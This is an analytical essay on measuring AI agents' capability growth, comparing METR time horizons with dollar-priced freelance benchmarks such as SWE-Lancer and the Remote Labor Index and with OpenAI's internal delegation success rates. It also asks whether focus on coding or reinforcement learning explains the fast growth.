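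Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best of the first models tested, completing 26.2% of the coding jobs and choosing correctly in 44.9% of the management decisions. On Diamond, the public half of the dataset, it would have earned $208,050 out of $500,800, or 42%. This share is much higher than its success rate on coding because it includes the management decisions, which a model can also get right by guessing.

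OpenAI's later results cover only the coding jobs, so they can't be compared with the $208,050. The table's figures come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) and *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), except those for the two GPT-5.1 models, which come from The Decoder.

| Model | Result published | Coding jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | February 2025 | 26.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | August 2025 | $34,000 |
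| o3 | August 2025 | $86,000 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | $112,000 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | November 2025 | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 79.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | February 2026 | 74.6% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | 81.4% |

Progress on these jobs was about as fast as on METR's software tasks, where the log-odds of success rose by 0.15 to 0.17 a month. Between the first and last rows, a year apart, the log-odds rose by 0.21 a month. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model in the first row, was already several months old in February 2025, and counting from its release gives 0.13 to 0.16. The comparison is rough because the models used different scaffolds and OpenAI does not say whether its later percentages are shares of jobs or of dollars.

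SWE-Lancer seems to be going out of use. The best score rose by only 1.5 points between November and February. For its next release, GPT-5.4, OpenAI reported results on SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench instead.

### Why a dollar horizon has no meaning

In July 2025 METR checked whether job prices could replace minutes in its success curve, which would give the price at which a model succeeds half the time. It found that o1's success on SWE-Lancer was not significantly correlated with a job's price range. The result surprised METR because the jobs seem to need much the same skills as HCAST and SWE-bench Verified.

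If success does not clearly fall as prices rise, the horizon formula gives a meaningless result. Suppose a model passes 40% of $250 jobs and 38% of $1,000 jobs. The slope is 0.04 per doubling of the price, and the curve crosses 50% at 31 cents. If the model had passed 42% of the $1,000 jobs instead, the slope would be negative and the curve would cross 50% at about $224,000, with success more likely above that price than below it. A handful of jobs could change the result from 31 cents to $224,000.

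METR's finding covers one model, and a correlation that isn't statistically significant may still be real. But a relationship as strong as the one with human time should have been easy to see, because SWE-Lancer's prices span more than nine doublings. With a slope of 0.6, a model that passes 40% of $250 jobs would pass only 17% of $1,000 jobs.

METR suggests reporting the share of the available money that a model earns, or a plain average of its successes. Both still have a clear meaning because they add up results and require no assumptions about which jobs are hard.

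### Equal success, different earnings

The two measures can differ widely. For example, a set of ten jobs might be worth $12,000 in total, with eight paying $250 each, one paying $2,000 and one paying $8,000.

| | Jobs passed | Success rate | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | five at $250 | 50% | $1,250 |
| Model B | three at $250, plus the $2,000 and $8,000 jobs | 50% | $10,750 |
| Model B, second run | the same, without the $8,000 job | 40% | $2,750 |

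On SWE-Lancer, the $32,000 job counts as much as 640 of the $50 fixes. Model B earns almost nine times as much as model A, but if price is a poor measure of difficulty, this doesn't mean it is better at programming. One unlucky run would also remove three quarters of model B's earnings.

This happens with real models too. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 240 freelance projects of many kinds. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each completed five of them (2.1%), but Grok 4 earned $858 and Sonnet 4.5 earned $1,280. GPT-5, working through a graphical desktop, also earned $858 but completed only two projects.

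Earnings are also capped at the total value of the jobs, so their growth can't be compared with a doubling time for horizons. A model that already earns half of that total can double its earnings only once more, while its horizon can keep doubling as long as someone can find longer tasks.

### What else goes into a price

METR does not explain the missing correlation, but several causes are plausible. Clients in a hurry pay more for the same work. A large company may offer $1,000 for a repair that a small one would list at $200, and a freelancer in a low-wage country can accept a price that an American could not live on. Clients also like round numbers, which hides small differences between jobs.

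If nobody solves a $1,000 job and the client raises the offer to $4,000, the recorded price doubles twice although the work has not changed. Hard jobs probably stay open longer, so raising the offer should make price a better guide to difficulty. It would make price a worse guide if the job stayed open because the description was confusing or the right people were busy that week.

Even if a job's price measured human effort perfectly, it might not predict how hard the job is for an AI system. One of the larger SWE-Lancer jobs was to add video playback on the web, iPhones, Android phones and desktop computers. Checking four versions takes a person many hours, but the fourth version may be no harder for a model to write than the first.

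### Does price measure value instead?

There is a good argument for reporting earnings. Price is meant to measure value, so a $32,000 feature should count for more than a $50 fix, however hard either is. The expensive jobs matter most when estimating how much of a particular freelance market AI could take over.

Still, a job's price is what the client paid for the labour, and the client usually hopes to gain more than that. Prices also change over time. Those in *Remote Labor Index* mostly date from the previous five years and are not adjusted for inflation, and competition from AI could lower the price of the work that AI does well. The kind of work that clients post is changing too. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more work.

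Earnings also leave out what the AI system costs to run. Mazeika and colleagues account for this by calculating how much less the whole set of projects would cost if each went to the cheapest human or AI able to do it acceptably. That calculation ignores the cost of failed attempts, which was small at first, when the average attempt cost $2.34. In the latest round, Claude Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on a project and succeeded on about one in six. A client who paid for every attempt might therefore spend as much as $950 per acceptable result, more than the average project's price of $633. Most attempts cost less than the limit, so the real figure is lower, but the client would also have to sort the acceptable results from the failures.

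AI scores also differ widely across benchmarks of economically valuable work. On GDPval, a set of well-specified tasks from 44 occupations, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals in 70.9% of comparisons. The same model completed 2.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed both benchmarks and expect AI to become more useful in practice as scores on them rise. But they warn that the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI can do a whole job.

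So the defence works for total earnings, but it can't rescue a dollar horizon, which would be a statement about difficulty.

### Projects with both prices and hours

The Remote Labor Index records both prices and working times, so the two can be compared, whereas SWE-Lancer has only prices. It comes from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI. Most of its projects are in fields such as video animation, 3D modelling, architecture, graphic design and audio. Only a small share are software projects, including web and game development.

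The professionals who did the work reported what they earned and how long they took. The median project cost $200 and took 11.5 hours, but a few very large projects raised the averages to $633 and 28.9 hours. Three human evaluators compare each AI result with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of AI results they accept.

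The best agent in October 2025, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. Evaluators called 46% of the AI results poor quality and 36% incomplete, and some agents delivered eight seconds of video when the client wanted eight minutes. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports much higher rates by July 2026. GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, compared with a previous record of 4.2%. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives 16.1% for Fable 5, based on an earlier count that US export controls had cut short at 218 projects. If the model had failed all 22 missing projects, its rate would still have been 14.6%.

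The success rate rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in about eight and a half months, an increase in log-odds of 0.23 a month. This is faster than on METR's software tasks, although most of these projects are not software. The difference may not be real, because Manus's 2.5% represents only six projects, and sampling error alone allows anything from about 0.14 to 0.33 a month. The test conditions also improved. The newer agents had larger budgets and up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent criticised each result until it was satisfied or the budget ran out. Still, the data make it unlikely that AI made no progress on this kind of work while it improved at coding.

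Scale Labs' public ranking, the *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, orders models by automation rate rather than dollars earned and has no results for Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) tried both models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* and found that neither met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees.

### Success does not fall with hours either

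Now that the models' success rates are no longer near zero, the Center for AI Safety looked for a time horizon in the data but found none. Success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects took people longer. The models still cannot transcribe music, which a professional can do quickly, but they can finish some digital art and coding projects in minutes that take people hours.

A shortage of successes probably doesn't fully explain this. If Fable 5's results followed a slope of 0.6, it would complete roughly 33% of the shortest third of projects and 4% of the longest third. With around 70 timed projects in each third, a difference that large would be hard to miss.

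Combining fields could still hide a relationship between project length and success within each one. Suppose models fail at music, where projects take two hours, and do well at interactive charts, where projects take 20 hours. Success would then rise with length overall, even if long chart projects were harder than short ones. The Center for AI Safety accepts that longer tasks are harder for AI in specific fields such as coding. There are too few successes so far to check whether this holds within each field.

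SWE-Lancer doesn't have that excuse, since all of its jobs are software. Noisy prices are the obvious suspect, and the Remote Labor Index gives an idea of how noisy they would have to be. In its data the logarithms of price and hours have a correlation of 0.785. Both are roughly log-normal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve, so the ratio of mean to median gives the spread of each, and hours turn out to be 0.89 times as spread out as prices. If success fell with hours at a slope of 0.6, and price mattered only because it reflects hours, the slope against price would be about

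0.6 × 0.785 × 0.89 = 0.42

A model that passed 40% of $250 jobs would then pass 22% of $1,000 jobs. Ordinary noise in prices would therefore weaken the relationship between price and success rate but not eliminate it. Either SWE-Lancer's prices reflect working time much less closely than assumed here, or the length of these jobs had little effect on o1's success rate.

### From dollars to hours

If prices and hours are this closely correlated, dividing a project's price by an hourly rate should give an estimate of its hours. The median project in the Remote Labor Index works out at about $17 an hour. Given the same spreads and correlation, about 80% of projects should pay between $5 and $60 an hour, and a project's price should predict its hours to within a factor of three about 80% of the time. METR gives the same margin for a single timing of its own tasks, so on this evidence a price would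 estimate a project's hours about as accurately as timing one person doing it.

That is almost certainly too optimistic. Freelancers reported both numbers from memory or from their own records, and anyone who remembered only the price could work out plausible hours from their usual rate. Some prices are also the freelancer's own estimate of a fair price.

The hourly rate used to convert dollars to hours strongly affects the estimated time horizon. SWE-Lancer's average job of about $700 would take 41 hours at $17 an hour, but seven at the $100 an hour that METR pays its contractors. The difference is two and a half doublings, or ten months of progress at four months per doubling. Using prices instead of hours would distort the estimated doubling time less. In the Remote Labor Index, a project that takes twice as long costs about 1.8 times as much, which corresponds to a k of 0.88 and would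 make a four-month doubling time look like four and a half months.

But dividing every price by $17 to get hours changes only the units, so if success does not fall as prices rise, it does not fall as the hours rise either. METR's later finding that agents do worse on costlier tasks doesn't support the conversion, because it compares tasks of the same length.

Timing developers on a sample of SWE-Lancer jobs would show whether the problem is that prices are a bad proxy for job length. If o1 succeeded less often on jobs that took developers longer, researchers could ignore the prices and fit a normal time horizon to the dataset using the measured hours. If its success rate did not fall with job length, length would matter less on real paid jobs than on METR's tasks, which would be a more serious problem for the time horizon than a bad proxy.

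## Work delegated to agents inside AI companies

AI companies keep records of the work their staff hand to agents every day. Nobody designed these tasks as a test, so they include vague requests, half-documented tools and ideas that turn out not to work. In OpenAI's records, agents succeed far less often than METR's curves predict for tasks of the same length, but their success rates have risen about as fast as METR's trend implies.

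### How OpenAI counts a success

OpenAI's post *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) describes how the company analyses its researchers' sessions with coding agents. An AI agent sorts the tasks by how long a person would probably need and looks for evidence of how each one turned out. The task lengths are therefore times annotated by an AI. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

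OpenAI leaves out tasks whose outcome the classifier could not establish. If those were a fifth of all tasks, a published success rate of 46% could correspond to a rate between 37% and 57% across all tasks. The missing tasks probably include much of the open-ended work, where success is hard to define, so verifiable tasks are likely overrepresented in the published rates.

Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026, but over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. The hours are estimates of how long a person would take, although Fortune (2026) described them as the time the agents took.

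OpenAI's follow-up of 18 November, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), reports success rates without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the figures for two bands. The last column, calculated from these figures, shows how fast the log-odds of success rose.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 | Rise in log-odds per month |
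|---|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | 0.15 |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | 0.18 |

OpenAI updated its method for this comparison, so the new rates do not continue the September series.

The type of work matters at least as much as its length. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve finished models. The other 75% of these coding tasks can include some that agents finished after a researcher stepped in, so Udinmwen (2026) goes too far in calling this a 75% failure rate in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

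In September, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. If we extend the October rates to tasks of three working days, agents would complete only about 17% of them unaided. The same distinction explains how both can be true, because the intern works under human direction.

### An unaided horizon of about two hours

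Two bands are just enough to fit a success curve. Taking the middle of each band on a logarithmic scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours) gives these results:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Slope (β) | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| 50% horizon | 51 min | 2 h 13 min |
| 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min |

On METR's tasks, the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, have a 50% horizon of about 40 hours. With a slope of 0.6, such a model should complete 91% of tasks in the shorter band and 84% in the longer one, whereas OpenAI's researchers got 46% and 35%. METR's latest trend line gives a horizon of about 34 hours for mid-October, 15 times the internal 50% horizon.

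The 80% horizons in the table are much less certain, because they are far shorter than the two-hour tasks at the bottom of the shorter band. They also grew much less than the 50% horizons.

### Tens of times shorter, by Naam's count

Naam makes the comparison at 80% success and includes Google as well as OpenAI. The ratios show how many times longer the forecast or benchmark-based horizon is than the company's internal one:

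| Compared with the internal 80% horizon | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| METR-based estimate for the same model | 33 | 41 |
| Original AI 2027 scenario | 111 | 114 |
| METR-based estimate for the best model on 1 September | 133 | 177 |

AI 2027 is a scenario of very rapid AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The METR-based estimate in the last row is 26.7 hours. Dividing it by 133 and 177 gives internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. The OpenAI figure is close to the 16 minutes that the two published bands imply.

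Naam takes the Google data from the company's documentation for its Gemini 4 Argon model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that AI has not significantly accelerated AI research and development from end to end, though AI is automating some components of the work while people remain involved. Those conclusions are compatible with a short unaided horizon but don't imply a specific number of minutes.

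The benchmark side of the ratios needs an extra step, because METR has not measured a horizon for every model. Naam starts from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. A conversion of this kind uses models that have both an ECI score and a METR horizon. Analysts fit a line to them,

log₂ h = a + b × ECI

and read off the horizon h for any other model from its ECI score. The constant b is the number of doublings per point of ECI.

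An error in the line has a large effect on the estimated horizons of the newest models. METR's older suite gave no reliable horizons above 16 hours, so higher values are extrapolated. An error of two doublings changes a ratio fourfold. The best model's ECI may also reflect strengths, such as mathematics, that help less with software.

Naam's figure of 26.7 hours looks too high. METR's November trend line gives a 50% horizon of about 26 hours for the start of September. With a slope of 0.6, that implies an 80% horizon of five hours. If Naam's figure is an 80% horizon, like the internal ones, it is about five times too long by METR's later measurements. Replacing it with five hours lowers the OpenAI ratio from 133 to about 26.

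That is close to Naam's own ratio of 33 for the same model. This is a better comparison than the larger ratios, which compare the best model from any company with work done inside OpenAI and Google. Naam discusses the objection that Anthropic may be far ahead, in which case part of the 133 reflects Anthropic's lead over OpenAI. Comparing results for the same model removes that problem. Anthropic has not published comparable success rates, and Naam criticises the company for it.

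The gap is probably around 30-fold at 80% success and 15-fold at 50% success. Both gaps are much too large for the choice of curve to explain.

### Why the level is so much lower

Part of the gap comes from counting only unaided successes. An intervention might rescue an agent that was going wrong, but it might also supply a preference or fact missing from the researcher's request. METR writes its task descriptions to be complete, so agents working on them have less need to ask. In September's data, successes with help outnumbered those without among four-to-eight-hour tasks. If that was also true in March under the newer method, counting successes with help would have raised the success rate from 13% to at least 26% and lengthened the horizon by a factor of about 2.4.

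Missing context could have a larger effect. OpenAI's researchers know their own code, past experiments and unwritten habits, while an agent has to find this information in files or do without it. OpenAI defines a task's length as the time a human would take, but the definition does not specify whether that human already works there. If so, the lengths are times for people who already have this context, and METR's contractors would take longer on the same tasks.

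It is hard to say how much longer. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. Applying those ratios to OpenAI's two-hour horizon would lengthen it to 11 to 40 hours, enough to close most or all of the gap. Adding the contractors' extra 64 to 93 minutes instead would make a two-hour task only 1.5 to 1.7 times as long. The real adjustment for OpenAI's work probably lies between these estimates, since a newcomer would need far more than an hour and a half to learn the research systems of a company that size.

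Epoch AI's trials on its own work also suggest that context matters. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use tools as an employee would. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average. That score gives partial credit, so the share of tasks done to a professional standard would be lower.

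### Impossible tasks

Some requests are impossible for any agent. The data may not exist, two instructions may conflict, or the researcher may want an improvement that the method cannot deliver. Naam lists this problem among the objections to the comparison, and it matters much more at 80% success than at 50%.

Suppose that 10% of tasks are impossible. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, an agent has to complete 89% of the possible ones, and it can do that only on shorter tasks. With a slope of 0.6, the horizons shrink as follows:

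| Share of impossible tasks | 50% horizon shorter by a factor of | 80% horizon shorter by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| 15% | 1.5 | 5 |
| 19% | 1.7 | 32 |
| 20% or more | 1.8 or more | no 80% horizon exists |

If 19% of OpenAI's internal tasks were impossible, that alone would account for almost all of Naam's 33-fold ratio. Classifier errors would have a similar but weaker effect. If the classifier mislabeled 10% of successes and 10% of failures, the measured 80% horizon would be about half the true one, while the 50% horizon would not change.

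Impossible tasks explain much less of the gap at 50%. About 45% of the tasks would have to be impossible to produce a 15-fold difference. METR's trend line was at about nine hours in March, so even with 45% of tasks impossible, agents should have completed about a third of the four-to-eight-hour tasks, but they completed 13%. Many of the tasks must have been possible but too hard for the agents of the time.

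The 50% horizon is therefore the fairer basis for comparing internal work with METR's tasks. Naam's concern about reliability is still reasonable, because anyone who delegates real work also has to deal with impossible or badly described requests.

Results on Kinniment and colleagues' costlier tasks are closer to OpenAI's figures, but they differ too little from results on the cheaper tasks to explain a 15-fold gap in horizons. A stricter standard of success may explain some of the rest, since horizons on SWE-bench Verified were also much shorter when maintainers reviewed the solutions.

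### Is progress slower too?

Naam argues that the internal horizons also grow much more slowly than forecasts imply, based on OpenAI's 80% horizons from June to October. The two published bands also suggest slow growth at 80%, from 13 to 16 minutes in seven months. At 50%, however, their doubling time is five months, compared with METR's 3.6 months.

All of these rates are uncertain. If agents had completed 15% of the longer tasks in March instead of 13%, the 50% horizon would have doubled every 3.6 months, the same as METR's rate, and the 80% horizon would have almost tripled. An AI classifier could easily be off by two percentage points.

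Success rates are a more reliable guide than the estimated horizons because they require no extrapolation to 50% or 80%. The log-odds of success rose by 0.15 and 0.18 per month on OpenAI's two bands, close to the 0.15 to 0.17 on METR's software tasks. By this measure, agents improved about as quickly on delegated work as on the benchmark, although they started from a much lower level.

That comparison assumes that researchers delegated the same kind of work in October as in March, and OpenAI warns that they may not have. Its September post reports that its researchers increasingly delegate longer and higher-level tasks. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, reports a similar change among users outside the company of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The share of individual users who submitted at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours rose nearly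 tenfold in the first half of 2026.

The bias in the published rates comes from tasks that are harder for their length. Longer tasks add little bias, because OpenAI compares tasks within the same length band. A researcher who trusts an agent more might give it a three-hour job with a vaguer description, or in a less familiar part of the code. If such changes had lowered October's success rates by six to eight percentage points, they would explain the whole difference between doubling times of 5 and 3.6 months.

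A growing share of impossible tasks would slow growth in the 80% horizon much more. A constant share shortens every horizon by the same factor, so it doesn't change the doubling time. But if the share rises from 15% to 19% as researchers become more ambitious, the 80% horizon falls to less than a sixth of its previous length. At METR's rate of growth, that would cancel more than nine months of progress. This is a good reason not to conclude much from slow growth in the 80% horizon over a single summer.

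Changes in delegation can also make progress look faster. OpenAI reports a notable increase in the use of agents to monitor training runs, the kind of work they do best. In a band made up only of monitoring and serving code, raising the share of monitoring from 20% to 40% would lift the overall success rate from 36% to 47%, even if the agents did not improve.

Larger budgets may also have helped. At list prices, the value of the median researcher's daily agent use rose from a little over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October. EconoTimes notes that the recent rise partly reflects more activity and more expensive models, so spending per task may have grown much less. Larger budgets can also lengthen METR's horizons, but a company's own researchers have unusually easy access to computing power.

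Missing context mostly affects how long agents' task horizons are at a given time. Its effect on how fast they grow depends on whether agents get better at finding what they need in a company's files and messages. The writer Benjamin Todd concludes from METR's messiness results that AI is still on track to handle messy work, but later.

The length of that delay depends on the doubling time. Going from an unaided horizon of 2.2 hours to one of 40 hours takes about 4.2 doublings. Agents inside OpenAI would reach 40 hours around January 2028 if each doubling takes 3.6 months, or around July 2028 if each takes five months. OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028.

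## Does developers' focus on coding explain the fast growth?

Software horizons may double every few months simply because AI companies put so much work into coding. In that case, METR's curve would be a poor guide to fields the companies care less about. Horizons in those fields should grow more slowly, then speed up once the companies start training models for them.

The training method could matter more than the subject. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works best on tasks where success can be checked quickly and reliably. If the training method explains the fast growth, mathematics should keep pace with coding, and work that depends on judgement should lag behind both.

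Models may instead be getting more capable in general, not just at coding. If so, growth rates should be similar across fields, and a model that does well on one test should do well on the others. Alternatively, flaws in the datasets may distort the comparison between fields. In that case, doubling times should change when researchers correct the human completion times.

Several of these explanations can be true at once. For instance, training on code might teach a model to plan and recover from mistakes in any kind of work.

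### How much effort goes into coding?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all offer agents for programmers (Codex, Claude Code and Antigravity), and money is an obvious reason. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that an agent can do a one-hour coding task for about $0.30, when a person would charge $30. Todd also reports that Anthropic's revenue has grown about tenfold a year, compared with three- to fourfold for OpenAI. Anthropic is known for its coding models, so this fits the idea that coding pays, but Todd's figures do not separate coding from other sales. OpenAI and Anthropic also say they want to automate AI research, much of which is programming.

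Even if coding gets the most effort, developers also put a good deal into other fields. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes programming and mathematics as "areas that labs have explicitly targeted for improvement". According to Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, developers invest heavily in specialised training data, including practice environments for particular industries.

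We would most like to know how each company divides its training between fields. The companies have these figures. Anthropic showed METR its training compute in each domain, according to a METR statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). But METR reports in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

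Inferring developers' effort from the results is no substitute for those figures, because any pattern of growth would fit the explanation. The fast improvement in mathematics would be taken as evidence that developers worked on it, and the slow improvement on office tasks as evidence that they did not.

Effort on a single field can produce fast growth there and nowhere else. Epoch AI gives the example of chess, where a METR-style analysis would have given programs of the early 1990s horizons of hours or even days. Those programs could do nothing else, though some researchers at the time thought chess highly relevant to building general AI. By contrast, a single language model does all the tasks, so skills from one field may carry over to others.

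### The speed-up of 2024

If reinforcement learning explains the recent growth, horizons should have started growing faster when companies began to use it heavily. The obvious marker of that shift is the September 2024 release of OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model. Epoch AI finds that growth in METR's horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024, which fits this timing. However, it also finds a larger speed-up, of 90%, in its Capabilities Index (ECI) in April 2024, five months before o1-preview's release and so too early to fit this explanation.

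The index scores of a few leading models show why the timing is awkward:

| Model | Release | Trained to reason at length? | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | no | 125.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | no | 126.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 | no | 134.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | no | 137.2 |
| o1 | December 2024 | yes | 142.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | yes | 150.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | yes | 154.0 |

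Models without reasoning training gained less than a point in the year after GPT-4, then almost 11 points in the year after Claude 3 Opus. From o1 to Gemini 3 Pro, reasoning models gained about 13 points a year, which is only a little faster. On these figures, reasoning training gave a jump of seven or eight points at the end of 2024, on top of growth that had already sped up for some other reason.

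I would be cautious about this because the early scores are very uncertain. Epoch AI's interval for GPT-4's score runs from 115 to 133. If the true score were 120, the flat year would look much less flat.

In April 2026, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress and checked how well each predicted later results. For the ECI, METR's horizons and an index of mathematics tests, fitting one straight line to reasoning models and another to other models predicted best. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast, though that ratio compares them with the whole period since 2023, including the flat year. Several other accelerating curves also predicted well, so the analysis cannot show that reasoning training caused the change.

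The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no speed-up. It tests models on writing code for unusual machine learning problems, with five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed their reinforcement learning at this kind of set-up. But the data cover only about a year before reasoning models, so a change in pace would be easy to miss.

Companies rapidly expanded reinforcement learning in 2025. Someone who expected the largest gains from it on easily checked programming tasks might have predicted an eight-hour horizon by August, but GPT-5's was a little over two hours. This is evidence against coding horizons growing as fast as the amount of reinforcement learning, but not against a smaller effect.

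The opposite worry was that the fast growth would soon end. Reinforcement learning began as a small part of training, so companies could multiply their spending on it for a while without raising total costs much. They can't keep doing this once it takes up much of the budget, so horizons might return to doubling every seven months. Kinniment and colleagues found no sign of this slowdown by November 2026, since the upper end of their interval for the doubling time is 4.9 months.

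### Do benchmark scores share a common factor?

The best evidence for a general trend is that models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Epoch AI ranked models on pairs of benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73 between the rankings. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. If coding were a separate skill that developers had trained by itself, we would expect a much larger difference.

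A principal component analysis gives a similar result. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models. In the data behind the ECI, Epoch AI found that this sum accounts for about half of the variation, with a positive weight on every benchmark.

But part of this agreement comes from scores rising over time. Suppose two skills have nothing in common except that developers improve both every year. If release date accounts for 73% of the variation in each, the scores will have a correlation of 0.73, even though no general ability links them. Epoch AI itself warns that benchmarks covering long periods correlate more strongly for this reason, and gives METR's horizons and FrontierMath as examples.

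We could remove the effect of release date by comparing only models released at about the same time. In the example above, narrowing the range of release dates to a quarter of its width would cut the correlation from 0.73 to about 0.14. If models of the same age also differ in some general ability, the correlation should stay well above 0.14.

Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that in psychology, general intelligence refers to correlations between abilities, not to how many abilities someone has. A model could become good at a hundred things because its developer worked on each separately.

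Epoch AI calls these two possibilities the "deep" and the "contingent" world. In the deep world, one underlying ability controls performance on all tasks, so improving that ability is enough to improve them all. In the contingent world, each skill needs its own work, and scores rise together only because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

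The second component in Epoch AI's analysis is weak evidence for the contingent world. It is borderline significant and mostly separates Anthropic's Claude models from OpenAI's. The Claude models were relatively good at office simulations and computer use, and relatively poor at vision and the hardest mathematics. Epoch AI thinks this reflects Anthropic's focus on coding agents. If so, the work on coding agents did not by itself make the models excel at mathematics.

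That weakness did not last, since Claude Fable 5 later scored 87.8% on FrontierMath's hardest problems. We can't tell from the scores whether Anthropic began to work on mathematics or its models' general ability caught up.

Other researchers have not settled the number of factors either. The *ADELE technical blog* notes that one 2023 study, by Burnell and colleagues, found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while another, by Ilić, found only one.

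### How much of the index is coding and mathematics?

Even a strong common factor would prove little about other work if the benchmarks were mostly coding and mathematics. Epoch AI lists the 12 benchmarks that matter most to the common component, with their weights. Grouping them by subject gives:

| Type of test | Benchmarks | Share of the listed weight |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | Aider polyglot, WeirdML, SWE-bench Verified, GSO-Bench | 33% |
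| Designing objects by writing code | CadEval | 8% |
| Mathematics | Mock AIME, FrontierMath (two parts) | 23% |
| Other | GPQA Diamond, LiveBench, SimpleBench, Balrog | 36% |

Coding and mathematics therefore make up between 56% and 64% of the weight. The true share is a little higher because LiveBench also includes coding and mathematics questions. Still, GPQA Diamond has the largest single weight, and its science questions don't require programming, so the component reflects more than coding ability.

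I am more worried that all 12 have results that a program can score, even Balrog, which consists of games. If reinforcement learning had improved models only at checkable tasks, the index could have risen just as it did. The index is reasonable evidence against an effect limited to coding, but very little evidence against one limited to checkable tasks.

The mix also changes near the top of the scale. Epoch AI explains that results on harder benchmarks are more informative about general capability, and that easy tests cannot separate models with nearly perfect scores. Todd's best guess is that mathematics determines much of the index at the high end.

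METR's horizons follow the combined capability index fairly well. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the index predicted them better than most single benchmarks, whose median R² was 0.62. A few single benchmarks did better, but probably by chance, since those comparisons covered at most 13 models. If METR's tasks measured a narrow coding skill, a broad index should predict the horizons less well than a good coding benchmark would. This is only a weak test, because there are so few models and most of the index is coding and mathematics.

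### Anthropic's faster index

Anthropic has its own version of the index, the AECI, which METR used in its November 2026 assessment. It covers hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to the web notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Todd guesses that the AECI contains more agentic coding than Epoch AI's version.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on choices in the analysis. With models from all developers included, the figure is 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's figure may be higher because its earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

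News coverage tended to omit an important qualification, which is that METR's conclusion concerns capabilities on well-specified tasks, where we would expect reinforcement learning to work best. For example, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. The speed-up could be real without changing open-ended work much.

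If METR's horizons rise in step with the index, a 1.9-fold speed-up should shorten a doubling time of four months to 2.1 months, and a 1.4-fold speed-up to 2.9. METR's November update estimated 3.6 months, which is longer than either, but the interval around that estimate extends down to 2.1. The update also covers only public models. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at those could conclude that progress jumped once, with Mythos Preview, and otherwise kept the same pace. Adding Anthropic's unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7-fold to 1.9-fold.

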